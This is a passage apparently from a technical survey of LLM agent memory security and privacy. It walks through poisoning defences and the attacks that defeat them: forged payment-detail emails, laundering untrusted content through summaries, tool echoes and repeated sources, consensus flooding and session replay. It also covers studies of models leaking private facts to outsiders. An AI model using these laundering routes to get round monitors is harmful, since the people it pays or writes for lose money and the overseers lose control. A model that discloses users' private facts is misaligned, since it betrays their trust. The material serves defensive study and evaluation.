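Faizan proposes scoring each item by adding points for warning signs. An instruction to remember something or change the agent's future behaviour adds 30 points, as does a contact, domain or vendor new to the organisation. A contradiction with an existing item adds 40, and any change to a sensitive category, such as payment instructions, adds 20. Depending on the score, the gate rejects the item, quarantines it, prompts the user or marks it as untrusted.

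Case A scores at least 60, for the contradiction and the sensitive category, and 90 if the email also introduces an unknown contact. This scoring works better than a detector here because neither of the first two signals depends on suspicious wording. However, the contradiction counts only if memory already holds Norden's old account. For a new supplier's first invoice, a forged account number would score no higher than a genuine one.

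Faizan gives no threshold for these points and reports no test of them. The demonstration program in the same post uses different rules, adding 25 points for each of four word patterns and 25 if the user has not confirmed the item. The agent refuses to use anything that scores 50 or more. Simple rules like these are easy to explain, but their results depend heavily on which signals the developer picks. An unconfirmed sentence giving Norden's new account number matches none of the patterns, so it would score 25 and pass, while a harmless unconfirmed note containing the word "vendor" would score 50 and fail.

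### Consistency across memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares related memories with one another when the agent recalls them, so it can catch items that passed the write gate. For each recalled item, the model explains how the item bears on the current request, and the program reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations. The program drops items whose chains diverge too far from the others and saves those chains as "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

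They tested this on an agent that answers questions from health records, using an existing poisoning attack. With GPT-4o-mini and one of two retrieval systems, attack success fell from 100% to 2.13% at the retrieval stage, but only from 100% to 36.17% on the finished task. Across the four combinations of model and retrieval system, attack success on the finished task ranged from 6.38% to 36.17%. The paper's headline claim of a reduction of over 95% therefore describes the retrieval stage, not the finished task.

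Accuracy on harmless health-record questions fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in the first of those combinations, fell by 1.5 and 9.7 points in two others, and rose slightly in the fourth. Accuracy on a general question-answering task rose in three of the four combinations.

The method needs several comparable memories. End-to-end attack success was 4.25% when Wei and colleagues recalled eight items per request, and 42.13% when they recalled two. Mara's assistant might have only two items about Norden's account, the old number and the new one. Torres and colleagues think the method does not apply to stores of facts, which contain no chains of reasoning to compare. The adaptation tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips validation when there is only one record.

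A majority can also be wrong. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries until they form the consensus. The check would tend to drop honest changes too. If ten old invoices show Norden's previous account number, the correct new one is the outlier.

### A gate and a recall screen together

Torres and colleagues tested a more complete defence, AM-Sentry, in July 2026. It combines one of three write policies, which differ in strictness, with an optional screen when memories are recalled. Under every policy, a language model judges each candidate memory. The two stricter policies then use ordinary code to apply fixed formulas to the model's scores.

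The most lenient policy, S1, has the model decide only whether the information might be useful later.

S2 has the model score four properties from 0 to 1: how identifiable and trustworthy the origin is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how risky its type is ($t$), and how useful it is ($u$). The code admits the item if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6.$$

The second condition is meant to keep out risky content, but it can't stop case A. Under the scoring guide, a fact has $t=0$ and contact information has $t=0.1$, so their risk never exceeds 0.1, whoever sent them. Even a workflow from an untrusted email passes, with a risk of $0.7\times0.8=0.56$, though an instruction from the same email scores 0.8 and fails. An essential item also passes the usefulness test with zero reliability, since $0.6\times1=0.6$.

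S3 scores each candidate on a seven-item checklist, where a high score means safe. The code rejects a candidate that scores below 0.6 on vulnerability, meaning the potential to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. Otherwise it computes $F=0.6C+0.4N$, where $C$ averages the scores for sensitivity and source trust, and $N$ averages those for contradiction, instruction, verifiability and justification. It rejects the candidate if $F<0.4$. A second model then looks for signs that an injection compromised the first model, and can still reject the candidate.

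Norden's email would probably fail the vulnerability check, and so would a genuine change of account. If the email passed, the result could depend on a single score. Suppose the model gives it 0 for sensitivity, 0.3 for source, 0.5 each for contradiction and verifiability, and 1 for the other two. Then $F=0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.75=0.39$, and the code rejects the email. If the model instead gives it 1 for verifiability, $F$ rises to 0.44 and the email goes on to the second model.

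The recall screen rechecks each item in light of the current request. It drops items that are irrelevant, contain directives from untrusted sources, contain unverifiable claims from outside, or contradict trusted information.

The tests covered five memory systems, each running on four models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent built its memory from 32 emails and calendar events in a simulated working week. The researchers then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, by email or calendar invitation. The defence results below are for polite or factual messages, which were the hardest to detect. For comparison, the researchers tested A-MAC, a gate from *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) that selects memories for their long-term value and doesn't check for attacks.

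| Write policy | Share of poisoned items stored |
|---|---|
| None | about 98% |
| A-MAC | 84% on average, 54% at the lowest |
| S1 | about 97% with GPT, 80% with DeepSeek, nearly all with Gemini |
| S2 | 71% at the lowest with GPT, 70–84% with Gemini |
| S3 | **15%** on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; **77%** with Llama |

Judging information by its usefulness barely helps, because a false account number looks as useful to the agent as a true one. Only S3 blocked most attacks, and it needed a capable model. Llama did poorly with the detailed checklist.

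The recall screen closed much of that gap. With both S3 and the screen, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in under 12% of trials on average for each of the three stronger models, and in 20% for Llama. Without any defence, stored items changed the agent's behaviour in roughly 60% of trials.

To test whether the policies made the agents less useful, Torres and colleagues asked each agent to recall facts from the simulated week and use them in tasks. Some facts, such as a meeting time, changed during the week. They scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For the A-Mem system, F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with GPT and Gemini under S3 or the screen. DeepSeek stayed close to its baseline, and Llama lost accuracy from S1 onwards because it blocked many legitimate items. The share of correct tool calls held steady or, with GPT, generally rose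 as the policy became stricter. ExpeL, which stores records of past attempts, tended to lose more as the policies tightened.

These drawbacks look small, but the utility test may be easy for the gate to pass. All five sample events in the paper come from inside the user's company, and S3 gives internal sources a high trust score. A real assistant also has to remember true and important news from suppliers and clients. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition, tested only email and calendar invitations, and did not try attackers who knew about the defence. An attacker who had read the checklist could write text designed to pass it, so the 12% figure is best read as a result against attackers unaware of the defence.

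### When a false item looks true

If a forged email and a genuine one contain the same words, a gate that checks only the text has to treat them alike. It can block more of these forgeries only by blocking more of the genuine emails. Better models will catch clumsier fakes, but they can't remove this limit. Doing better requires information from outside the text, such as a source that code has recorded, a conflict with an older item, or a phone call to Norden.

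The harm may not be present in any one item. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,227 test cases, including attacks that spread a false claim over several plausible items and attacks that stay dormant until a particular task comes up. Checks made when an item was written to memory suppressed single, openly harmful items well but did not reliably stop these two kinds of attack. Rules based on the kind of claim may work better against these attacks, because a fragment containing a new account number is still a payment detail, and an instruction meant for the end of the month is still a standing instruction. Gao and colleagues didn't test such rules, and the gate would have to recognise the kind of claim correctly each time.

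Accuracy checks can also reject correct facts. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model rates how well the available context supports a candidate item. It does this five times, and the item is stored if the average rating is at least 0.7. On short synthetic texts, this cut the share of false items in memory from 50% to 1.2% and kept every correct fact. On long conversations, where the gate checked 50 pairs of correct and altered facts against what memory already held, 34.1% of the stored items were false and only 58% of the correct facts were kept. On a set of shorter, more focused conversations, it kept 93% of the correct facts, but 36.7% of the stored items were false. According to Zhang and Li, the correct facts it rejects are mainly those that the source only implies.

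Such a gate can catch an assistant's misreading of Norden's email by checking the candidate against its source, but it can't catch a fraudulent claim that the assistant copied accurately, because the email supports that claim.

Losing two correct facts in five would defeat the purpose of a memory, so strict treatment makes sense only where an error would do serious harm. The evidence log also makes caution less of a problem, since Mara can search it for anything the gate held back. Her assistant can store a supplier's remark about late deliveries with little scrutiny, because a mistake there might waste a few minutes. Changes of bank details are rare enough that she can check each one.

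## Keeping the origin label through summaries, trusted tools and repetition

The write gate's record for Norden's new account number covers only one memory item. While the email is in the context, though, the assistant may repeat the number in a summary, pass it to a tool, or find it again in another document. Each copy that reaches memory becomes a new item with its own source. If the program records only the immediate source, the copy's record may name the assistant or Mara's accounting software, with no link back to the email.

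*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways content can lose its untrusted-origin label like this, and proposes a defence meant to keep the label attached in all three.

### Three laundering routes in case A

The simplest way to lose the origin label is through the agent's own summary. On Friday, the assistant condenses the week's work into a note that lists Norden's new account number among the supplier changes. Because the assistant wrote the note, a program that labels each item with its creator will label it "the assistant". In a later session, the number looks like something the assistant already knew.

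A trusted tool can also return untrusted input. The assistant passes the email's attached invoice to Mara's accounting software, which reads it and returns the supplier's name and account number. The software works correctly, and the developer has marked it as trusted. A program that trusts everything this tool returns will trust whatever the sender typed into the invoice.

Repetition can also look like agreement between sources. A fraudster can send a reminder from another address and put the same account number on a web page, so that memory holds several matching items. A defence that counts matching items treats them as confirmation, although one person wrote them all. This can also happen without fraud, if Norden's bookkeeper copies the mistyped digit from the email into the next two invoices.

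*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes losing an item's provenance from laundering it. Provenance loss removes the information about where an item came from. Laundering occurs when the item then appears to have a stronger role than its origin justifies. For example, a note labeled "source unknown" has lost its provenance, but a cautious program still would not make a payment based on it. A program that treats the missing source as a trusted one might.

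Summaries very often lose the origin of outside content unless someone prevents it. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models write memories from sessions that contained outside content. In scenarios drawn from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Fewer of these memories led to harm. With the largest model and no defence, the agent carried out the unauthorised action in 49% of the malicious cases. The models were small by current standards, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for helpful memories but not for sources, so stronger models with better prompts may do better.

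Compaction is harder to control than a deliberate decision to remember something. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that developers can put a check where a memory manager decides what to save, whereas a summariser has to process the whole context. The paper traces the loss of provenance in released coding agents through to actions the agents executed.

A summary may even be labelled as the user's own message. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the program inserted the model's summary into the conversation as a user message. This matters for defences such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. In one test, the user named a payee, a notice gave a different account number as plain data, and the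 user then asked to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its list allowed a payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The list never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words.

### Why a later check of the text can't recover the source

A write gate that checks only the text can't tell a perfect forgery from the genuine notice. Fei and colleagues extend this to imperfect forgeries, with a bound on any system that reads only text. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote a certain record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the system allows a sensitive call, such as a payment, using the account number in that record. Then

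$$p_L-p_A\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a fraudster copies the format of Norden's real notices and picks a plausible number, the distance approaches 0, and so does the gap between the two probabilities.

The bound also helps explain why the detectors tested at the write gate caught injected commands more easily than false facts. An injected command addresses the model, which ordinary business documents never do, while a false account number looks like the account numbers in real invoices. In Fei and colleagues' tests, frontier models often flagged injected commands as suspicious in their summaries but rarely flagged injected data.

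The program therefore has to record the source while that information is still available. Wang and colleagues also want every write to include its supporting evidence and the operation that produced it, so that a later check can distinguish a raw observation from an extracted fact, an inference or a revision.

### What it means for a label to be malleable

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's trust by transforming the item, without the consent of anyone trusted. There are three levels of trust, ordered as untrusted $\sqsubset$ agent $\sqsubset$ trusted. A defence $D$ assigns a level to each item $x$, and $\mathcal{A}^*$ is the set of all sequences of the three laundering transformations. The defence is malleable if

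$$\exists\,x,\ \exists\,\tau\in\mathcal{A}^*:\quad D(\tau(x))\sqsupset D(x),$$

and non-malleable if $D(\tau(x))\sqsubseteq D(x)$ for every item and every sequence. For example, take a detector that distrusts Norden's email because of its urgent tone but trusts the assistant's calm summary of it. The summary is $\tau(x)$, its level is higher than the email's, and so the detector is malleable.

The term comes from *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, which is about the exceptions that every labelling system needs. An attacker who can influence when a program declassifies or endorses something can exploit these exceptions. The paper's condition combines two requirements. *Robust declassification* means that an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm*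 (2026) gives a one-line example of a violation, in which a program publishes $p = u\times s$, where $s$ is secret and the attacker chooses $u$. By changing $u$ from zero to one, the attacker obtains the secret. *Transparent endorsement* means that a program may raise the trust of a value only if whoever supplied the value could read it. This would rule out, for example, a sealed bid made by adding one euro to a rival's sealed bid.

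Louck describes the new defence as an instance of this theory, but it matches the theory only loosely. Louck uses "transparent endorsement" to mean that only a trusted party can raise an item's trust, so untrusted data can't be used to endorse itself. The 2017 condition is about what the supplier of the data could see. Louck keeps the principle that an attacker must not influence the exceptions, and needs separate proofs for the rest.

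### TMA-NM step by step

The defence, TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"), is a monitor written in ordinary code that sits between the agent and its memory and tools.

The monitor labels each item that enters memory by the channel it arrived on, never by its wording. This origin label determines how the agent may use the item. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action, such as a payment, a changed setting or an outbound call. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers. Untrusted outside content has no authority, although the agent may mention it along with its source. Norden's email is untrusted outside content, despite the line in it claiming that the bank has confirmed the change.

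Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest trust level among them, as in Biba's low-water mark policy, so Friday's summary is as untrusted as the email. The monitor treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every argument and recalled item passed to it is trusted. It doesn't track data inside the tool. The accounting software is on the list, but the invoice it read was untrusted, so the account number it returns is untrusted.

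Endorsement requires at least two independent trusted sources, or a fresh authorisation from the user. Sources count as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify. Emails and web pages don't count, however many there are, because none of them is trusted. The user's authorisation can be used only once, for one specific action with a specific tool, account and amount. If the account number changes between Mara's approval and the payment, the approval is void.

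The monitor also keeps a log of writes, endorsements and decisions. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The log helps with auditing but doesn't block anything.

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor runs this procedure:

1. Take the security-relevant value $v$ from the proposed call, for example the account number.
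2. Collect the set $U$ of recalled untrusted items that push the agent towards $v$.
3. If $U$ is empty, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, collect the set $C$ of independent trusted sources that support $v$. If $|C|\ge 2$, endorse the items in $U$ and allow the action.
5. If the user has freshly authorised exactly this action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
6. In all other cases, deny the action.

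In case A, $U$ contains the note about the email and perhaps Friday's summary. No trusted source supports the new number, so the monitor blocks the payment until Mara authorises it. The result is the same if the wrong number was an honest mistake.

A private user like Mara may seldom have two independent sources for a supplier's account number, and without them every such payment needs her approval. The procedure endorses stored items only in step 4, so they remain untrusted after she approves the payment in step 5, and next month's invoice needs her approval again. Much of the protection depends on how carefully people read such requests.

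### The three theorems

Louck described the sequence of write, recall and action in TLA⁺, a language for specifying systems as states and transitions, and used a program to enumerate every state the model can reach. The security condition forbids any item of untrusted origin from causing a consequential action without enough independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources.

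By Theorem 1, any gate violates the condition if it decides from an item's content or from a derivation record that laundering can break. In the enumeration, this failure takes three moves: storing untrusted content, paraphrasing it and acting on it. By Theorem 2, the condition also fails if the monitor doesn't fix the origin at write time, so this step is necessary within the model. By Theorem 3, a gate that follows TMA-NM's rules satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

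A real store has far more than three items. To extend Theorem 3, Louck wrote down a stronger property, an inductive invariant, and had the program check that every transition preserves it, even from states the model could never reach. Louck argued by hand that this check carries over to any number of items and sessions, and says that a fully mechanised proof remains to be done.

The theorems cover less than their names might suggest. In the model, paraphrasing an existing item changes its text and derivation record but not its origin field. When a real agent writes a summary, however, it creates a new item, and code has to determine that item's origin. Theorem 3 therefore establishes that labels are enough if they survive, but whether they survive in a running agent depends on the implementation. Louck also notes that the final step is safe almost by definition, because the model permits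 an action only when it meets the security condition.

### The benchmark

Louck tested TMA-NM and four alternatives on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. The scenarios covered twelve fields, such as finance, travel and healthcare, and the actions included making payments, buying things, changing settings and sending data. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's consequential action.

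| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Supported legitimate actions allowed | Unsupported legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | **68%** | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | **47%** | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | **0%** | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack, but laundered attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. The fourth row represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, on the assumption that they treat everything in memory as clean. TMA-NM let through none of the 192 attempts on each route, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2% for the success rate per route. Its drawback, shown in the last column, is that it always asked the user when a legitimate action depended on untrusted information that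 nothing else supported.

The lineage figure follows directly from how the baseline works. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tool echoes and 61% through repetition. The lineage baseline blocks repetition and lets the other two routes through, and

$$\frac{74+68+0}{3}\approx 47.$$

So the result depends on the decision that a summary breaks the lineage record.

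In a separate ablation, Louck switched off one part of the defence at a time. Without origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, at 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those that forged a confirmation. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 77% of tasks, down from 96%, because legitimate outside information could no longer lead to action. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the task completion rate.

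To test whether the content-scoring baseline was badly tuned, Louck had a language model score each item for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and varied the threshold for blocking. The test used 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions on three models.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
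| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold stopped the attacks without stopping most of the useful work. This agrees with Fei and colleagues' bound, although a better judge could do somewhat better where the forged and genuine texts still differ. The judge may still be useful as an additional filter, because at a threshold of 75 it allowed every legitimate action and less than half as many attacks as at 100.

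Louck also connected the monitor to the memory product Mem0, which rewrites and merges what it stores. The monitor kept the origin records outside Mem0, so rewriting an item couldn't change its label. Across 96 attack episodes on six models, the attack succeeded in 50% without the monitor and 0% with it (confidence interval 0 to 3.8%). Both setups allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. This test is stronger evidence than the main benchmark is that labels can survive in real software, but it rests on only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

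The check itself costs almost nothing. A decision takes 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for asking a model to judge the content.

### How MemLineage handles the same problem

Louck's main point of comparison is *MemLineage*, which also tries to preserve an item's ancestry. In its design, the writer of each item signs it cryptographically, and the program links the item to everything that was in the context at the time. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the older item, or parent, influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is worse, and a derived item $c$ with parents $P_c$ gets the level

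$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\ \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\tau\,]\cdot\mathrm{trust}(p).$$

The new item takes the least trusted level among parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An untrusted label therefore survives any chain of summaries in which every link's weight exceeds $\tau$. If no parent's weight exceeds $\tau$, the item counts as trusted.

Louck criticises this fallback because an attacker who can push the weights down gets a trusted item. But *MemLineage*'s own tests gave different results from Louck's 47%. In one test, the agent summarises an external document into memory in one session and recalls only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the agent sent the email that the document was meant to provoke, but lineage tracking blocked it. The results differ because of how the program sets the weights. In its simplest mode, *MemLineage* gives weight 1 to everything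 in the context, so paraphrasing can't break a link. Louck's baseline assumes that the link is gone and that the system falls back to trust. That can happen when a language model estimates the weights or when nobody has recorded a parent, but the baseline doesn't measure *MemLineage* in its simplest mode.

*MemLineage* documents such failures openly. If the agent stores a note without any recorded parent, the action goes through. It also goes through if the threshold is 0.3 and the untrusted parent has a weight of only 0.2. Long chains are a subtler problem. Suppose that the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary. After five summaries, the last link has a weight of

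$$0.9\times 0.7^4\approx 0.22,$$

which is below 0.3, so the label disappears, whereas it would have survived a single summary.

Stricter settings closed all three gaps. The setting that refuses sensitive actions based on items without a parent also blocked one of four harmless test workflows, in which the agent had to send an email that the user had directly asked it to remember. The other two settings blocked none of the four.

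Louck also tested a stricter version of the lineage baseline, which denies an action whenever the record is inconclusive. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0% on three models. For attacks through a tool echo it stayed at 74%, because the baseline treats the tool's output as properly trusted. All legitimate actions with an inconclusive record failed. Louck concedes that a lineage system that carried the origin along with the data would solve this, but counts any such system as a version of TMA-NM. On that reading, the two approaches differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty and in whether a tool's output inherits the trust of its input.

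Most tests in *MemLineage* follow a fixed script, so they can show that a mechanism works but don't measure its success rate. The tests with live models are small. GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive call in 25% of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*, but the confidence interval for the second result reaches 16%. *MemLineage* adds less than a millisecond per operation.

*MemLineage* also shows that a program can be too cautious about mixed contexts. In one test, a rule that denied every sensitive call when the context contained any untrusted text blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Judging each argument of the call separately, and replacing an attacker's value where a trusted one was available, let 9 of them through.

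### Where the protection could fail

TMA-NM depends entirely on correct labels at entry. Louck states this assumption and expects developers to authenticate each channel. Several of the product cases described earlier would violate this assumption. The text behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as a message from the user, and an installation script that overwrites a memory file bypasses the monitor. Xu and colleagues say that their defence, which uses a similar lowest-trust rule, also breaks if the platform mislabels content.

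Tools that store data are another weak point, because the rule for tools applies to one call at a time. If the assistant saves Norden's new number in Mara's address book and looks it up a month later, the second call contains only the name "Norden", which is trusted. The address book is also on the approved list, so the monitor would treat the returned number as trusted. The developer can prevent this by counting the save as a consequential action, which the monitor then checks, or by leaving the address book off the list.

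Correct labels on individual messages don't guarantee that the record as a whole is correct. Suppose Mara tells the assistant to use Norden's new account and an hour later tells it not to. If only her first message reaches the check, every label on it is right and the payment still goes to the wrong place. Fei and colleagues show that an attacker who can write to a saved session could replay, reorder or leave out user messages. In their design, the program tags each user message with a keyed code on arrival, carries the message unchanged through compaction, and checks that the list is complete and in order. If anything is missing, the agent gets no permissions. With this check, the agent completed no attacker action in 40 attacked episodes, and eight attacks designed to get around the check failed. But if Mara leaves it to a document to say where Norden banks, the check can't verify that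 information, and only authenticating the document's source would help.

The hardest practical problem may be step 2 of the procedure, which requires the monitor to identify which recalled items influenced a value. If it misses the email, $U$ is empty and step 3 allows the payment. In the main benchmark, the monitor had the true origin of every item, including derived ones. In a supporting study, Louck matched values by their text, and none of the 4,032 attack runs succeeded. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this matching by disguising the values. A model could also assemble an account number from fragments in several items, a case Louck leaves to future work. Xu and colleagues' rule is safer when the match is ambiguous, because it keeps every possible source and applies the lowest trust among them.

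Sources that look independent can share an origin. Louck simulated compromised sources on three models. With a threshold of two sources, the attack never succeeded with one compromised source, but it succeeded in 67% of runs with two independent ones. Two compromised sources from the same domain also succeeded in 67% of runs when the monitor counted them separately, but in none when it counted them as one. The monitor therefore has to track where each source gets its information. If Mara's accounting software and a supplier directory both took Norden's number from the same mistyped invoice, they would match but both be wrong.

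Louck built the defence, the scenarios and the rival defences. To reduce the risk of bias, Louck published the code and the rules for each baseline, and also adapted four attacks from other researchers' papers. These attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and never against TMA-NM. Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue entry, *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, documents no independent reproduction and notes that Promptfoo did not rerun the code. If the labels are correct, the zero success rates against TMA-NM are believable, because they follow from the rule. Finding out how often the labels are correct would require a test in an agent that somebody else built, with its own tools and summaries.

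Finally, TMA-NM checks actions but not answers. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including this one. If Mara asks where Norden banks, the assistant may give her the new number, and she may enter it on her bank's website herself, where the monitor can't check the payment. A warning about the source might make her hesitate, but the surest way to keep a stored claim from influencing an answer is to leave it out of the context.

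## Limiting which memories are recalled for a task

Leaving an item out of the context also protects Mara's privacy, because the model can't copy a fact from memory into a message if it never read that fact. In case B, the client learns about the hospital only because the program loaded Mara's remark before the assistant wrote the email. Ordinary code can decide what the model sees at recall.

Filtering the finished message is harder, because the filter has to recognise the treatment in whatever words the model used, such as "a standing medical commitment". Liu (2026) adds in *Authorization Before Context* that checking the answer can't show what the model had read, because a model can give an acceptable answer with a forbidden fact in its context. Restricting recall covers only memory, though. If Mara's calendar has an entry for the hospital and the assistant can search it, the assistant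 may find out about the treatment there.

### How contextual integrity judges case B

To decide what to leave out, a developer needs some idea of what makes a disclosure wrong. Keeping all health information secret would be too strict, since Mara's doctor needs hers. Much of the research uses *contextual integrity*, an account of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which it is shared).

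When Mara tells the assistant about her treatment, she is both subject and sender, and she shares the fact on the understood terms that the assistant will use it to plan her week. When the assistant mentions the treatment in an email to the client, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the recipient and terms change. The email violates contextual integrity, even though the fact is true and Mara shared it willingly, because the norms of business scheduling call for a free time slot, not a medical reason. Mentioning the treatment would be fine in an email to the hospital about parking.

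A program can't apply the theory directly as a rule, because people disagree about norms and a client may also be a friend. The sensitivity labels used so far are lists of permitted readers, so they specify only the recipient.

### How often models share the wrong facts

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured this kind of failure without an attacker. They invented ten users with about 147 remembered facts each and gave models about 46 writing tasks per user, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. Each prompt included all the user's memories. GPT-5 had labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task under three different attitudes to privacy, and the test counted only the labels that were the same under all three. A typical task had 7 facts that belonged in the message and 84 that did not.

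Each model attempted every task five times. The violation rate below is the share of facts that a model revealed in at least one task where they were inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **14.8%** | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
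| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | **59.1%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | **69.1%** | 57.6% |

These are worst-case figures, so they don't mean GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. With one attempt per task, it had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The cumulative figure still matters for an assistant that writes Mara's email for years.

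Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have received. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy reduced violations but also made its responses less complete.

In another experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's prompt constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily while completeness stayed level. Removing inappropriate facts before the model reads them should therefore prevent leaks without making the message less useful, if the program can tell which ones to remove.

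The benchmark has weaknesses. It tested 2025 models without tools, and one of them, GPT-5, also supplied the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark because many memories make sense only alongside others and much of the released data has no labels. Some labels are probably missing on purpose, since the benchmark leaves disputed cases unlabelled.

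*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in newer models. It gave 18 models 200 questions alongside memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases, and the rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. A case counted as a failure if any of three answers went wrong. The answers went to the user, so the models misused memories but did not disclose them to an outsider. Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for cases that models would fail, so 53% is a poor estimate of the everyday rate.

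*CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, tested agents that retrieve workplace information and write to people inside and outside the team's usual chain of command. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. The problem can return after a model update. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can lead a model to mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

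*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested Gemini, a deployed product, with a real email tool. Gemini disclosed the remembered fact being tested to an outside recipient in 31.9% of tests, and 59 of 83 kinds of personal fact got out at least once. The prompts were adversarial or contained unintended triggers, so the tests are closer to case C than to case B. Gemini mostly protected identifiers but sent out details of a miscarriage and of heavy drinking, so a filter that looks only for passport and card numbers would miss what Mara cares about most.

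### Separate stores

The simplest way to narrow recall is to store memories separately. *Memory security best practices* from Zep, a company that sells agent memory, recommends a separate store for each user's conversations and another for shared reference material. The application should use the login, not anything the model produces, to determine whose store to open.

Separation by user doesn't help in case B, because all the data belongs to Mara. Separation by purpose would help, because an assistant that opens only her work store can't mention the hospital. But it also wouldn't have the information that Tuesdays are bad for her, so it might offer the client another Tuesday.

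New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes the same difficulty in legal terms. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes, but agents are useful because they combine data in ways nobody specified beforehand. Keeping memories strictly separate by project suits projects that don't overlap, such as Mara's work for two competing clients.

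### An audience label fixed at write time

The alternative is one store in which every item carries a sensitivity label. Liu's version uses the people who were present when the agent learned the fact. Let $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$ be that audience for item $m$, and $V(C)$ the people who can see the current conversation $C$. The program may load the item only if

$$V(C)\subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m).$$

If Mara tells Anna and Ben in a group chat that a launch has moved to May, the assistant may recall this in a later private chat with Ben, but not in a chat that includes Carl. The program gets the list of participants from the messaging service's records. If it can't determine who is present, it loads only public items. Nothing written in a planted item can widen the item's audience, but the item can still mislead people who are already in that audience.

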